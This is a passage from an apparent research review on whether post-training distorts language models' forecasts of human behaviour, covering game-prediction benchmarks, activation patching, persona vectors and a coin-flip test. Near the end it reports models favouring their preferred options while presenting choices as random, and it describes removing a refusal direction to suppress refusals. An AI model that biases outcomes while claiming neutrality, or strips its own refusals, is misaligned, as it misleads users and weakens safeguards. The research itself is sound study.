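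The study's comparison with human judgements doesn't establish whether the models expect people to be kinder than they are. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases and agreed unanimously on 61% of them. The models ranked the cases in much the same order as the annotators, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. But the annotators judged whether witnesses *should* report each crime. Agreement with them is evidence that a model knows people's moral views, and even a forecast that matched those views perfectly might predict behaviour poorly. The models did get the direction of the effects right, since earlier research found that witnesses report serious crimes more often and people close to them less often. The paper acknowledges that it can't establish how closely the models' forecasts match real behaviour.

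The study also can't show what training changed, because it didn't test base models. If a base model had predicted that people would say yes 20% of the time, a tuned model's 50% would be a large shift towards approved behaviour, even though it is still far below 90%. If the base model had also predicted 50%, training would not have changed this forecast.

The study compares four versions of OLMo, at two sizes and post-trained either to follow instructions or to reason. Their yes rates for what people do were 11%, 13%, 75% and 78%. The version at 75% had a yes rate of only 58% for whether reporting was right, which reverses the usual gap. Since all four answered the same prompts, they can't all predict human behavior well. Yes rates exaggerate small differences, and the effects of size and training are hard to separate in this comparison. But these results make it difficult to argue that post-training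 never affects what a model predicts about people.

### Changing only the point of view

The three questions about whistleblowing differ in more than their point of view, because one is about morality, one about habit and one about a decision. A cleaner test, which few experiments come close to, would keep the dilemma the same and change only whether the model takes part in it or observes it.

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices in written dilemmas with their choices in matching scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which they made an android's choices. Nine of the 12 models tested changed their behaviour significantly. But the game scenes also added images, dialogue and a memory of earlier events, so the change can't be attributed to the first-person role alone. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Garcia and colleagues, which found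 models unusually sensitive to personal framing in moral scenarios.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, made a smaller change. They asked models for the probability of success in everyday situations, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability of failure. In some versions, "a person" became "you" or "your friend". For the two models they tried, this changed the average score by less than 2 points. Their score is equivalent to

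score = probability of success + probability of failure − 100

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic, and 14 of their 16 models had one. But a model that gives both success and failure a 55% chance scores +10, although it favours neither. A model that gives success a 90% chance and failure 10% scores zero, even if success is actually unlikely. The score measures whether a model's two answers are consistent with each other, so its stability is little evidence of whether models are equally hopeful about themselves and others.

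*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) examines which features of an argument lead models to judge that it would change someone's mind, and compares the results with human data. Models judged either in the first person or as an outside observer predicting whether a reply would persuade the person who began a discussion. For most of the features on which the first-person judgments differed from the human data, the observer judgments were closer to it.

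Observers are biased too: people tend to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves, and a model that learned from human writing could reproduce this bias. Persuasion also differs from generosity. But the experiment and Huang and colleagues' results together suggest that researchers get more accurate information about people from a chat model when they ask it to observe than when they ask it to take part.

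## Whether base models predict people better than their tuned versions

A chat model's forecasts alone cannot show what post-training changed, because its base model might have made the same mistakes, so comparing the two directly is more informative. In two very large comparisons, base models usually predicted people better than their tuned versions, although the tuned versions were better on some kinds of decision. These results are harder to interpret for kindness, because the studies' scores don't distinguish between expecting too much kindness and expecting too little.

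### 120 pairs of models

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a tuned version from the same developer. Both models in a pair predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game. The researchers gave each model the rules and the record of play so far, took the probabilities it assigned to the decision tokens as its predictions, and correlated them with the participants' decisions. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The last two rows of the table come from separate tests with no repeated play, in which the models predicted what share of participants made each choice.

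| What people decided | Wins for base models | Wins for tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining: whether to accept a share of money that loses value each round | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion: whether to trust a seller and buy, over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation: whether to accept a price | 25 | 1 |
| Ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| One-round matrix games | 14 | 57 |
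| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, base models predicted people better than their tuned versions in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. These counts exclude comparisons in which neither model's correlation reached 0.3 or either model put too little probability on the decision tokens. Without these filters, the count was 380 to 100, so the filters increased the base models' share of wins but did not create their lead. The base models' advantage was also greater at larger sizes. In bargaining, the median gap between the base and tuned models' correlations was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

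The 120 pairs are not independent, because 32 are pairs of Qwen models and some pairs share a model. But the base models predicted people better in most comparisons within each of the seven largest families. Even the better models were only moderately accurate. No base or tuned model reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation, partly because different people make different choices in the same situation.

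The tuned models don't seem to have lost because they were playing the game themselves instead of predicting a person. Shapira and colleagues varied the instructions in the bargaining and negotiation games, and base models still won by 105 to 3 when the instructions asked for a prediction of what a participant had decided, and by 92 to 5 when they cast the model as an outside observer. When the instructions were to maximize personal gain, the score was 100 to 6. The chat format doesn't explain the result either. Across the four kinds of game, base models won about five times as often as tuned ones, whether both received plain text or the tuned model's chat format.

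These controls are weaker than the lopsided scores suggest, because a win count doesn't show how much an instruction helped. Suppose a base model has a correlation of 0.4, and asking for a prediction raises its tuned version from 0.1 to 0.3. The instruction has closed two thirds of the gap, but the base model still wins. The selfish instruction is also a poor test of whether a tuned model can portray selfish people. The participants were not chosen for being selfish, so a perfect portrayal of a selfish player might predict them badly.

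In BehaviorBench, chat models came closest to human data when they described a whole population. Reading only a single token also prevents a tuned model from doing this.

### Why the result reverses without a history

The one-round tests were large. The matrix games came from a set of 2,416 games with about 93,000 human decisions, and tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models in all 12 types of game. The lottery test had 1,001 pairs of gambles, with about 30 people choosing in each.

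The same reversal appears within the repeated games. In the first round, tuned models won by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Shapira and colleagues reasonably conclude that tuning did not make the models worse at everything. They think it taught the models to predict conduct that people endorse. Such predictions work for simple decisions but fail once players start to retaliate, bluff and build reputations.

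Another possible explanation, which has little to do with what people endorse, is that base models make better use of the participant's own earlier decisions, which the prompt contains from the second round onwards. Developers train a base model only to continue text, so it should be good at extending a pattern, such as predicting that someone who has refused three offers will probably refuse a fourth. In the first round there is no pattern to extend. A tuned model could have just as much information about people in general and still make worse use of the evidence about one person. In *Coopshift*, a longer history changed the choices of tuned models more than those of base models, which suggests that tuning affects how a model responds to past rounds. Shapira and colleagues list the use of history as a possible cause that still needs testing.

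The two explanations have different implications for simulated generosity. If tuned models predict what people endorse, they should overestimate how much strangers give even in a single dictator game. If they only make poor use of a player's history, they should have no special difficulty with a single dictator game.

### Two meanings of "normative"

Shapira and colleagues say that tuning makes models "normative". Here the word can describe either conduct that people approve of, such as being fair and cooperative, or what game theory recommends, which is usually a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone).

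The argument about human raters uses the first meaning, while the measurements use the second. In the one-round games, the tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with equilibrium play, compared with 0.28 for the base models. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.62, so moving towards equilibrium brought the models closer to people. The lotteries don't involve approved conduct in the sense of kindness, because nobody else's money is at stake, so the tuned models' advantage there must have another source, such as a better grasp of the odds.

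In many games the two meanings imply the same move, but in the dictator game they conflict. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that the recipient has no strategic power, so the equilibrium for a dictator who cares only about money is to give nothing. Most raters, however, would presumably approve of sharing. Tuning a model towards equilibrium play should therefore lower its forecast of giving, while tuning it towards approved conduct should raise it. GPT-4's forecasts were too high, which fits tuning towards approved conduct, but the shift that Shapira and colleagues measured in the one-round games was towards equilibrium play.

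A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict, since the equilibrium is for both players to defect. One of the 12 types of matrix game is called "dilemma", and the tuned models won there by 57 to 14. This score doesn't show whether their predictions leaned towards cooperation or defection. A model could win by correctly predicting which versions of the game lead more people to defect, even if it expected too much cooperation in every version.

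### Psych-201

Binz and colleagues tested a much wider range of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, covering tasks such as gambling, memorizing and judging whether a string of letters is a word. The score for each response is the negative log-likelihood:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the participant's actual response)

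A lower loss means a better prediction. When a participant keeps some money, the loss is 0.36 if the model gave that choice a probability of 0.7, and 1.20 if the probability was 0.3.

The researchers measured the gap between a base model and its tuned version as Cohen's d, the difference between their average losses divided by a standard deviation. Averaged over experiments, models tuned to follow instructions did worse than their base models by 0.11, and models tuned to reason did worse by 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, even 0.2 is a small effect, but the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

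The gap has also grown across generations of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. This suggests that the problem is not limited to early, crude forms of post-training. The widening gap does not necessarily mean that newer chat models predict people worse than older ones did, because the base models improved over the same period.

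Little of this evidence concerns generosity. Of the about 110 tasks that Psych-201 adds to an earlier dataset, Psych-101, seven are listed as economic games and two as moral judgement. The gap was largest in reasoning problems and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. People make characteristic mistakes in reasoning, and developers train models to avoid them, so it is not surprising that tuned models predict people less accurately there.

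Each transcript covers a participant's whole session, so the model can use many of that person's earlier responses to predict the next, as it can in the repeated games. A base model's ability to continue a pattern could help here too.

### Whether tuned models are just too certain

Tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, which would raise their loss even if that answer were the most common choice among people. Suppose that 30% of people share some money and 70% keep it. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives 5% to sharing and 95% to keeping has an average loss of 0.93. Both models would be right 70% of the time if their most likely answer were used as the prediction for every participant.

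Binz and colleagues used this fact to check whether excessive certainty explained their result. For experiments with a fixed set of options, they counted how often each model's most probable response matched the participant's. If tuning had only sharpened the probabilities, the tuned models should have been at least as accurate as the base models. They were less accurate, so tuning had also changed which responses were most probable.

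The main results come from plain transcripts, which suited the tuned models better than their own chat templates did, so an unsuitable chat format doesn't explain why the tuned models did worse. Adding mock interviews with personal details changed the predictions by only −0.02 to 0.02 on the same scale. The change was this small for both base and tuned models, so post-training can't be the main reason that these personas didn't help.

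Some post-training improves predictions. Fine-tuning Llama on the human responses in Psych-101 produced Centaur. This improved predictions on new tasks by 0.28, more than twice the average decline from instruction tuning. The harm therefore comes from what developers usually train models to do rather than from further training itself. But Centaur was trained from a base model, so this result doesn't show whether accuracy can be restored after preference training.

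### Questions on which people agree or disagree

A third comparison seems to contradict the first two. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other tasks, and tested how well 45 models predicted the distribution of a group's answers. The score compares a model with a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability:

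score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people)

The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move from one option to another for the two distributions to match. If 70% of people say yes and a model predicts 60%, its distance is 0.1. The uniform guess of 50% has a distance of 0.2, so the model scores 50. (In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance of the uniform guess across a whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.)

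Tuned models had the highest scores. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while the best base model, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, scored 15.9. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after tuning. Some smaller models scored lower after tuning. The tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored −21.4, much worse than a uniform guess.

Hu and colleagues then compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models, grouping the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly among all the options. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with broad agreement. The benefit fell steadily as disagreement increased, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. The correlation between disagreement and the benefit was −0.94, though this uses averages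 over groups of questions, which vary less than single questions do.

For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. The dictator game is also close to this point. With gifts in steps of 10%, the human choices that Capraro and colleagues collected have an entropy of at most 0.81. If the SimBench pattern applied to the dictator game, tuning would make little difference to the overall accuracy of a forecast. Tuning could still make the forecast overstate how much people give, if it improved accuracy elsewhere enough to offset that error.

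Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. They estimate that tuning raised scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by making the predicted distributions too narrow.

SimBench read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models to write out a percentage for each option, after checking that tuned models do considerably better this way. This is a fair way to find the best available forecaster, but it is less useful for finding out what tuning did, because the method changed along with the model. Shapira and colleagues and Binz and colleagues read probabilities from both kinds of model, which may be one reason that base models did so well in their tests. SimBench also contains only single questions with no history, and tuned models won most of Shapira and colleagues' comparisons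 in that setting too.

Even Centaur's ranking depends on the test. On SimBench it scored 8.5, better than its base model but well below the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama's 16.6. Predicting a participant's next response seems to be a partly separate ability from predicting how a population will divide on a survey question.

### Scores that ignore the direction of an error

None of the scores in these three studies can show a prosocial skew. Correlation is the clearest case, because it ignores any constant error. The table shows an invented example with four situations that differ in how tempting cheating is.

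| Situation | People who cooperate | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 80% |

If model A always overestimated cooperation by 20 percentage points, its predictions would still rise and fall exactly with people's behaviour, so its correlation would be 1. Model B could be right on average and never more than 10 points off, yet have a correlation of 0.95. Model A would win under the rules of the 120-pair study, which compares correlations.

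A uniform shift towards kindness in the tuned models would have left the correlations unchanged, so it can't by itself explain why the base models predicted people better. In bargaining, the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.39 for the base model and −0.27 for the tuned one, which tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to offers that people refused. For the largest Gemma 3, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.08. Tuning had changed these models' predictions of which offers people would accept, and not only of how accepting people are in general.

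A constant error lowers a model's likelihood score, but the score doesn't show the error's direction. If 30% of people share their money, a model that predicts 50% and one that predicts 14% both have an average loss of about 0.7, even though the first is much too optimistic about people and the second much too pessimistic. The SimBench score has the same limitation because it measures distance, which has no sign.

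In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that we can infer little from a loss of likelihood. They fine-tuned two small chat models on human-written answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange that other users had voted on. One version of the training weighted every answer to a question equally, while others gave more weight to popular answers or to unpopular ones. They then measured how much probability each model gave to human answers it had not seen.

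With strong weighting, favouring popular answers made the models worse at this than equal weighting did, in all four combinations of model and website. But favouring unpopular answers also made them worse. The researchers then did 40 more runs with the weights assigned to answers at random. All 40 had a higher loss than equal weighting, and the increase was at least as large as with the real votes.

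This happens because people wrote a particular mixture of answers, and weighting those answers unevenly trains the model on a different mixture. Forum answers differ greatly from choices in dictator games, but the same reasoning applies. A model trained by raters who preferred stingy choices would also become worse at predicting people. A higher loss after preference training is therefore expected whatever the raters liked, and is not evidence that the model has become too optimistic about human nature.

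One SimBench result looks closer to a prosocial skew. On a personality test for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people, all five of the best models did worse than a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment may prevent models from simulating traits that conflict with it. The models may have made people sound more scrupulous than they reported being, but making them sound more ruthless could have produced the same score. All five models are also tuned, so this result alone doesn't show that tuning caused the poor scores.

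Detecting a skew requires a signed error, which is the predicted rate minus the actual rate. The prisoner's dilemma data in the 120-pair study would be suitable, since they include 1,950 human choices between cooperating and defecting. If the tuned models' average predicted probability of cooperation were higher than the actual cooperation rate, and their base models' were not, that would be direct evidence that tuning had made the models overestimate how often people cooperate.

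### Which stage of training is responsible

None of these large comparisons isolates preference training from the other stages. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) says progress in separating the stages has been slow because few developers release intermediate checkpoints. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that even comparisons between checkpoints are observational and don't isolate the effect of one training objective. Each stage usually introduces new data as well as a new method.

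*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows how much the training data matter. The researchers followed three branches of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, sampling 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measuring how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
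|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained to reason at length | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, trained to answer directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO, the preference training stage, reduced variety almost six times as much in the Instruct branch as in the Think branch. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data used earlier in training. The Think branch learned from worked solutions by only two other models, and had lost so much variety before DPO that little remained. The Instruct branch learned from a broader mixture, but it started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its first figure combines that model's earlier loss with a partial recovery.

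The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their diversity, which shows that reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model's answers much. But most of their training rewarded abilities such as mathematics and coding, so rewards based on human approval would have to be tested separately.

A model whose answers vary as much as people's can still simulate people inaccurately if it gives the wrong proportions of selfish and generous answers.

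Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared models before and after preference training more directly. In four of their five pairs, both models could already follow instructions, and one had gone through an additional round of preference training. The fifth pair compared a base Llama 2 with its chat version. Each model played 150 different people and, twice for each person, named the colour that person associated with a word. If answers vary more between simulated people than between the same person's two attempts, the population contains real variety.

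On this measure, people scored 15.8 and every model scored far lower. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 points lower on average than their counterparts, although the Gemma pair was a partial exception. In a second task, about which animals or politicians are most alike, answers also varied less after preference training. So preference training probably reduced variety in these small models, but most of the gap between models and people in the colour task existed without it.

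Preference training can also push opinions in different directions depending on the algorithm, even when the preference data is the same. Bhatia and colleagues compared three methods this way and measured the change in the models' stances on immigration. The probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.11 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for RLHF, and by 0.18 with SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. With DPO, support barely changed and the probability of an opposing answer rose by 0.10. All three methods made neutral answers less common.

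Habits from supervised fine-tuning can also persist through later training stages. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviours that the Tülu 3 models had picked up from their fine-tuning data. DPO and reinforcement learning unpredictably strengthened some and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. If a chat model expects too much kindness from people, the cause could therefore be the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

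Yuan and colleagues best isolate the effect of preference training. They first fine-tuned their models on human answers, weighting each equally, and then applied DPO to pairs of answers from the same collection. People had written both answers in each pair, so training on text from other models could not explain any loss of human likeness. DPO made the models better at identifying which answers people preferred, but it lowered the probability they assigned to unseen human answers and made their own answers less like human ones in all four combinations of model and website.

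The researchers also tried to reverse the effects of ordinary post-training in standard chat models, whose answers a classifier could distinguish from human ones almost perfectly. Prompting them to write as an ordinary Reddit or Stack Exchange user made the answers shorter but recovered less of the variation between people. Training them on human answers worked much better, and the improvement carried over to the website they had not been trained on.

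A chat model can therefore become more like people again, at least in how it writes. This doesn't prove that the original information survived, because the human answers supplied new information. To test whether information about generosity survived, researchers could fine-tune a chat model on people's choices in games that involve no sharing, then check whether its forecasts for the dictator game become less generous.

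## Changes inside the network and in text outside the assistant's turns

Researchers can also look for what a chat model has kept from pretraining without training it further. They can examine the network's internal workings, or have the model continue text in which the assistant isn't speaking. They have found effects of post-training with both methods, but few of the experiments concern generosity.

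### Where a network keeps a fact

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a token. A base model and its tuned version normally have the same layers, so researchers can compare the two networks position by position or move a hidden state from one to the other.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did both with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using a technique called activation patching. They wrote pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to label a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". The procedure has three steps:

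1. Run the model on the true statement and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the false statement and save those as well.
3. Run it on the false statement again, but overwrite one hidden state with the one saved from the same position in the true statement.

The researchers then calculate

effect of the patch = log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

A high value means this layer and token carry information that makes the statement true. Repeating the third step for every layer and token maps where the network stores the fact.

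The maps for the base and chat versions of Llama were almost the same, with correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. The correlations are this high partly because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so positions that mattered little in both models match exactly. At some positions, the maps still differed by up to half the full scale.

Du and colleagues also patched hidden states between the base and tuned models. The base model's states almost always worked in the tuned model, but the tuned model's often failed in the base model. The researchers conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. However, the tuned model may not form the old representations by itself, even if it can use them when they are patched in.

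These results provide little evidence about knowledge of human conduct. The statements covered subjects such as cities, comparisons of numbers and Spanish translations, where raters have no reason to prefer a false answer. But they may well prefer a flattering answer about how much people share. The content could also change even if its location doesn't, since a network could store an inflated figure for human giving where its base model stored the accurate one.

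### Directions for truth and refusal

A second method is to find directions in the model's hidden states. For example, researchers can subtract the average hidden state for many false statements from the average for many true ones, which gives a list of numbers that points from "false" towards "true". Adding these numbers to a hidden state while the model is running, which researchers call steering, can make the model label a false statement as true.

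Du and colleagues found that the truth directions of the base and tuned Llama models were very similar. When applied to the chat model's hidden states, a classifier built from the base model's direction correctly separated true from false statements about cities 96% of the time, compared with 95% for a classifier built from the chat model's own direction. On a set of general facts, the base model's direction gave 81% accuracy and the chat model's own gave 82%.

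Refusal was different. The researchers computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, then removed it to suppress refusals or added it to cause them. The table shows how often the chat version of Llama refused. The fine-tuned model in the third row is Tülu 3, which comes from the same base model but had not yet had preference training.

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
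|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| The fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model. Post-training had changed how the network represents the assistant's decisions but preserved its general distinction between true and false. One would expect this if training changed the assistant's choices but not the model's knowledge.

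Even if the truth direction stays the same, a statement such as "Most people give a stranger less than half" could move from the true side to the false side. A researcher could test this by building the direction from facts about cities and applying it, in both the base and the tuned model, to statements about how people behave.

### Traits inherited from pretraining

Character traits also correspond to directions in a model's hidden states, and these directions seem to come largely from pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, three chat models answered questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The main difference between the roles' hidden states ran from fantastical characters at one end to professional ones at the other, with the default assistant near the professional end. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the same answers, its hidden states varied along nearly the same directions.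 The chat version had written those answers, so this shows that the base model distinguishes the same roles but not that it would write them the same way.

The researchers also took the direction that points towards the assistant in two tuned models and added it to their base models. The base models then completed "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists and consultants more often, and their self-descriptions more often included words such as "friendly" and "kind". The networks could therefore already represent a kind, helpful person before post-training. In the chat versions of Qwen and Llama, "generous" was among the five traits closest to the default assistant. In Gemma and Llama, "narcissist" and "hoarder" were among the five roles furthest from it.

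The role-play results also suggest why persona prompts can produce people who are too kind. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. After the researchers steered it slightly away from the assistant, its answer was that it had been born in São Paulo. For roles close to the assistant, a persona prompt may therefore produce only the assistant with a job title, in which case the assistant's generosity would be no evidence of how the network represents economists.

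Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They described a character named Alex, who might intend to cause harm, and had the model continue a situation such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. Usable directions for these traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and these early directions still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. Results were similar for Apertus 8B.

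A direction taken from text about Alex could change how the assistant answered, so the network must represent the two characters partly in the same way. Persona selection predicts this overlap, but the overlap would also allow training on the assistant to change Alex. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering towards evil or sycophancy had less effect after DPO. They tested the tuned models only in the chat format, so it isn't clear whether Alex had also become harder to steer towards evil.

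### What drives giving in the dictator game

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal causes of generosity in one model, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model divided $100 between itself and another player. On average, it gave away 46.4% with no persona, 49.1% as "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% as "a selfish decision maker".

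The two persona prompts differ by a single word, so differences between their hidden states should reflect the effect of that word. The researchers analysed the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. They selected the 2,048 features (0.024% of the total) that most strongly and consistently separated generous prompts from selfish ones. Some of these features made words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, and others raised the probability of words such as "split" and "equal".

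They then tested whether the features affected the model's choices. Of the 2,048 features, 328 were relatively more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning. Under the generous prompt, setting these 328 to their values from the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Giving fell by 1 point when they did the same with a similar number of features linked to quick judgements, and by 0.6 points with a random selection from the remaining features.

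The researchers also combined the features from both groups into a single direction and added it when the prompt assigned no persona. Steering one way moved the model's gifts towards an even split, and steering the other way moved them towards zero. In a trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering.

Giving more always means writing a larger number, so Zhang and colleagues used three arithmetic puzzles to check whether steering along the direction simply made the model write larger numbers. Steering barely changed the answers. But in the ultimatum game, positive steering also raised the smallest offer the model would accept. A more generous responder would accept less, so the direction seems to represent equal division more than altruism.

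Zhang and colleagues show that the tuned network can still represent keeping the money, and that this representation affects its choices. They didn't test a base model, so their study can't show whether post-training created the preference for near-equal splits, but the same analysis should be possible on the base model. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its tuned version, and that in one study fewer than 1% of features were specific to the tuned model. They warn, though, that current methods may find inherited features more easily than new ones.

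The study also covers only the model's own choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 7B's own choices with its forecasts of another player's choices. They built one direction from answers that favoured altruism or self-interest, and another from answers that expected other people to be altruistic or selfish. Adding the first direction raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. When the model predicted how much the other player would give it, the second direction changed the prediction more than the first did, and more reliably in the way intended.

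Sun and Zhang conclude that the network represents its own altruism and the altruism it expects from others in partly distinct ways. If so, training could make an assistant more generous without raising its forecasts of other people's generosity by as much, although the overlap would let some of the change spread to those forecasts. However, the prompts used to build the direction for expected altruism told the model to express optimism or pessimism about people, so that direction may represent a way of talking about people rather than the network's estimate of what they do.

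### A coin flip in the user's turn

The coin-flip experiment tests whether the effects of preference training spread to text outside the assistant's turns, without examining the network's internals. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request. The user will ask for the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, and for a program to release toxic chemicals into a city's water supply as harmfully as possible if it lands tails. The message stops just after the words "came up", and the model has to supply the next word.

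Claude gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The researchers then made 50 versions of the message by pairing each of five tasks the assistant prefers with each of five it avoids, and swapping which one went with heads. Across these versions, the tuned model gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model's probabilities typically stayed near 50%.

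The next word in this message is the user's, and post-training normally rewards only what the assistant writes. The correct forecast is known without human data because the coin is presumably fair. The tuned model's forecast was skewed toward the outcome the assistant prefers. GPT-4's overestimates of giving in the dictator game might be the same kind of error.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models, with 100 pairs of tasks in four arrangements each. With the probabilities of heads and tails scaled to add up to 100%, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless outcome about 83% and Gemma 3 27B gave it 79%, but Llama 3.1 8B gave it only 54%. The base models stayed close to 50%, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. The bias generally grew with size within each family, although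 one small Gemma chat model slightly favoured the harmful outcome.

Nguyen also tested checkpoints from two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo. For the Instruct version, the probability of the harmless outcome was about 55% in the base model, changed little after supervised fine-tuning and rose to about 70% after DPO. The Think version also went through DPO but never acquired the bias. Its preference pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct pairs contrasted chat answers. These results suggest that preference training on the assistant's conduct changed a prediction about someone else.

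Supervised fine-tuning changed the network internally even though its final prediction barely moved. When Nguyen read predictions from the intermediate layers of the Olmo base model, the harmless outcome reached about 66% before the last layers brought it back down. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of this hidden bias, and DPO then produced a stronger bias that persisted to the output.

### What the coin flip might mean

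The simplest explanation is persona leakage. If the assistant's generosity leaked in the same way, the network would overestimate how much strangers give. At least two other explanations are possible, and they have different implications for forecasts.

One possibility is that the tuned model has learned to steer text towards outcomes that the assistant prefers. In a short LessWrong post, Dumas suggests that Claude's persona may be doing this even outside its own turn. The completion would then be closer to an action than to a forecast. Models do something similar in their own answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when users asked for a random choice between activities, models favoured the ones they preferred while presenting the choice as random. The bias was much smaller when the model could call a tool that returned a fair coin flip. Claude had no such tool in the experiment by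 Marks and colleagues, so its own next word determined the result of the flip.

The other explanation is that the model infers what kind of conversation it is processing. Perhaps most of the dialogues used in post-training involve harmless requests. The model is also predicting what the user will type, which may differ from how the coin landed. A decent person who got tails might say "heads" to avoid asking for a way to poison a city. If so, the tuned model may overestimate how kind users are, which would itself be a prosocial skew.

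Nguyen argues against explanations based on the users in the training data. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so a model that learned about users from it should lean towards the harmful outcome. Nguyen also tested chat models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give bad advice, such as dangerous medical or financial recommendations, in reply to ordinary questions. Although the users in that data were harmless, the bias towards the harmless outcome shrank, and two of the three Llama 3.1 8B versions favoured the harmful one. The bias seems to depend more on the assistant's character than on the users in the training data.

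This doesn't rule out that the network is making an inference about the whole text. It might expect stories to go badly after training on an assistant that gives dangerous advice, and to go well after training on a good one. Marks and colleagues include a version of this explanation among their own. Nguyen found that the bias tended to be larger for pairs where the assistant more strongly preferred the harmless task, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.63 in six models. That fits leakage and steering, but the most objectionable tasks may also seem the most out of place in an ordinary conversation with an assistant.

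In every version of the coin-flip experiment so far, the coin decides what the assistant will have to do next. A useful next experiment would have the coin decide a human employee's task instead. A habit of steering towards the assistant's preferred tasks should then have little effect, but there should still be a bias if the assistant's values influence the model's text more generally. Nguyen leaves this test to future work. Until someone runs it, the coin-flip results are weak evidence about the dictator game, where a stranger's gift doesn't affect the assistant.

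### Text outside the chat format

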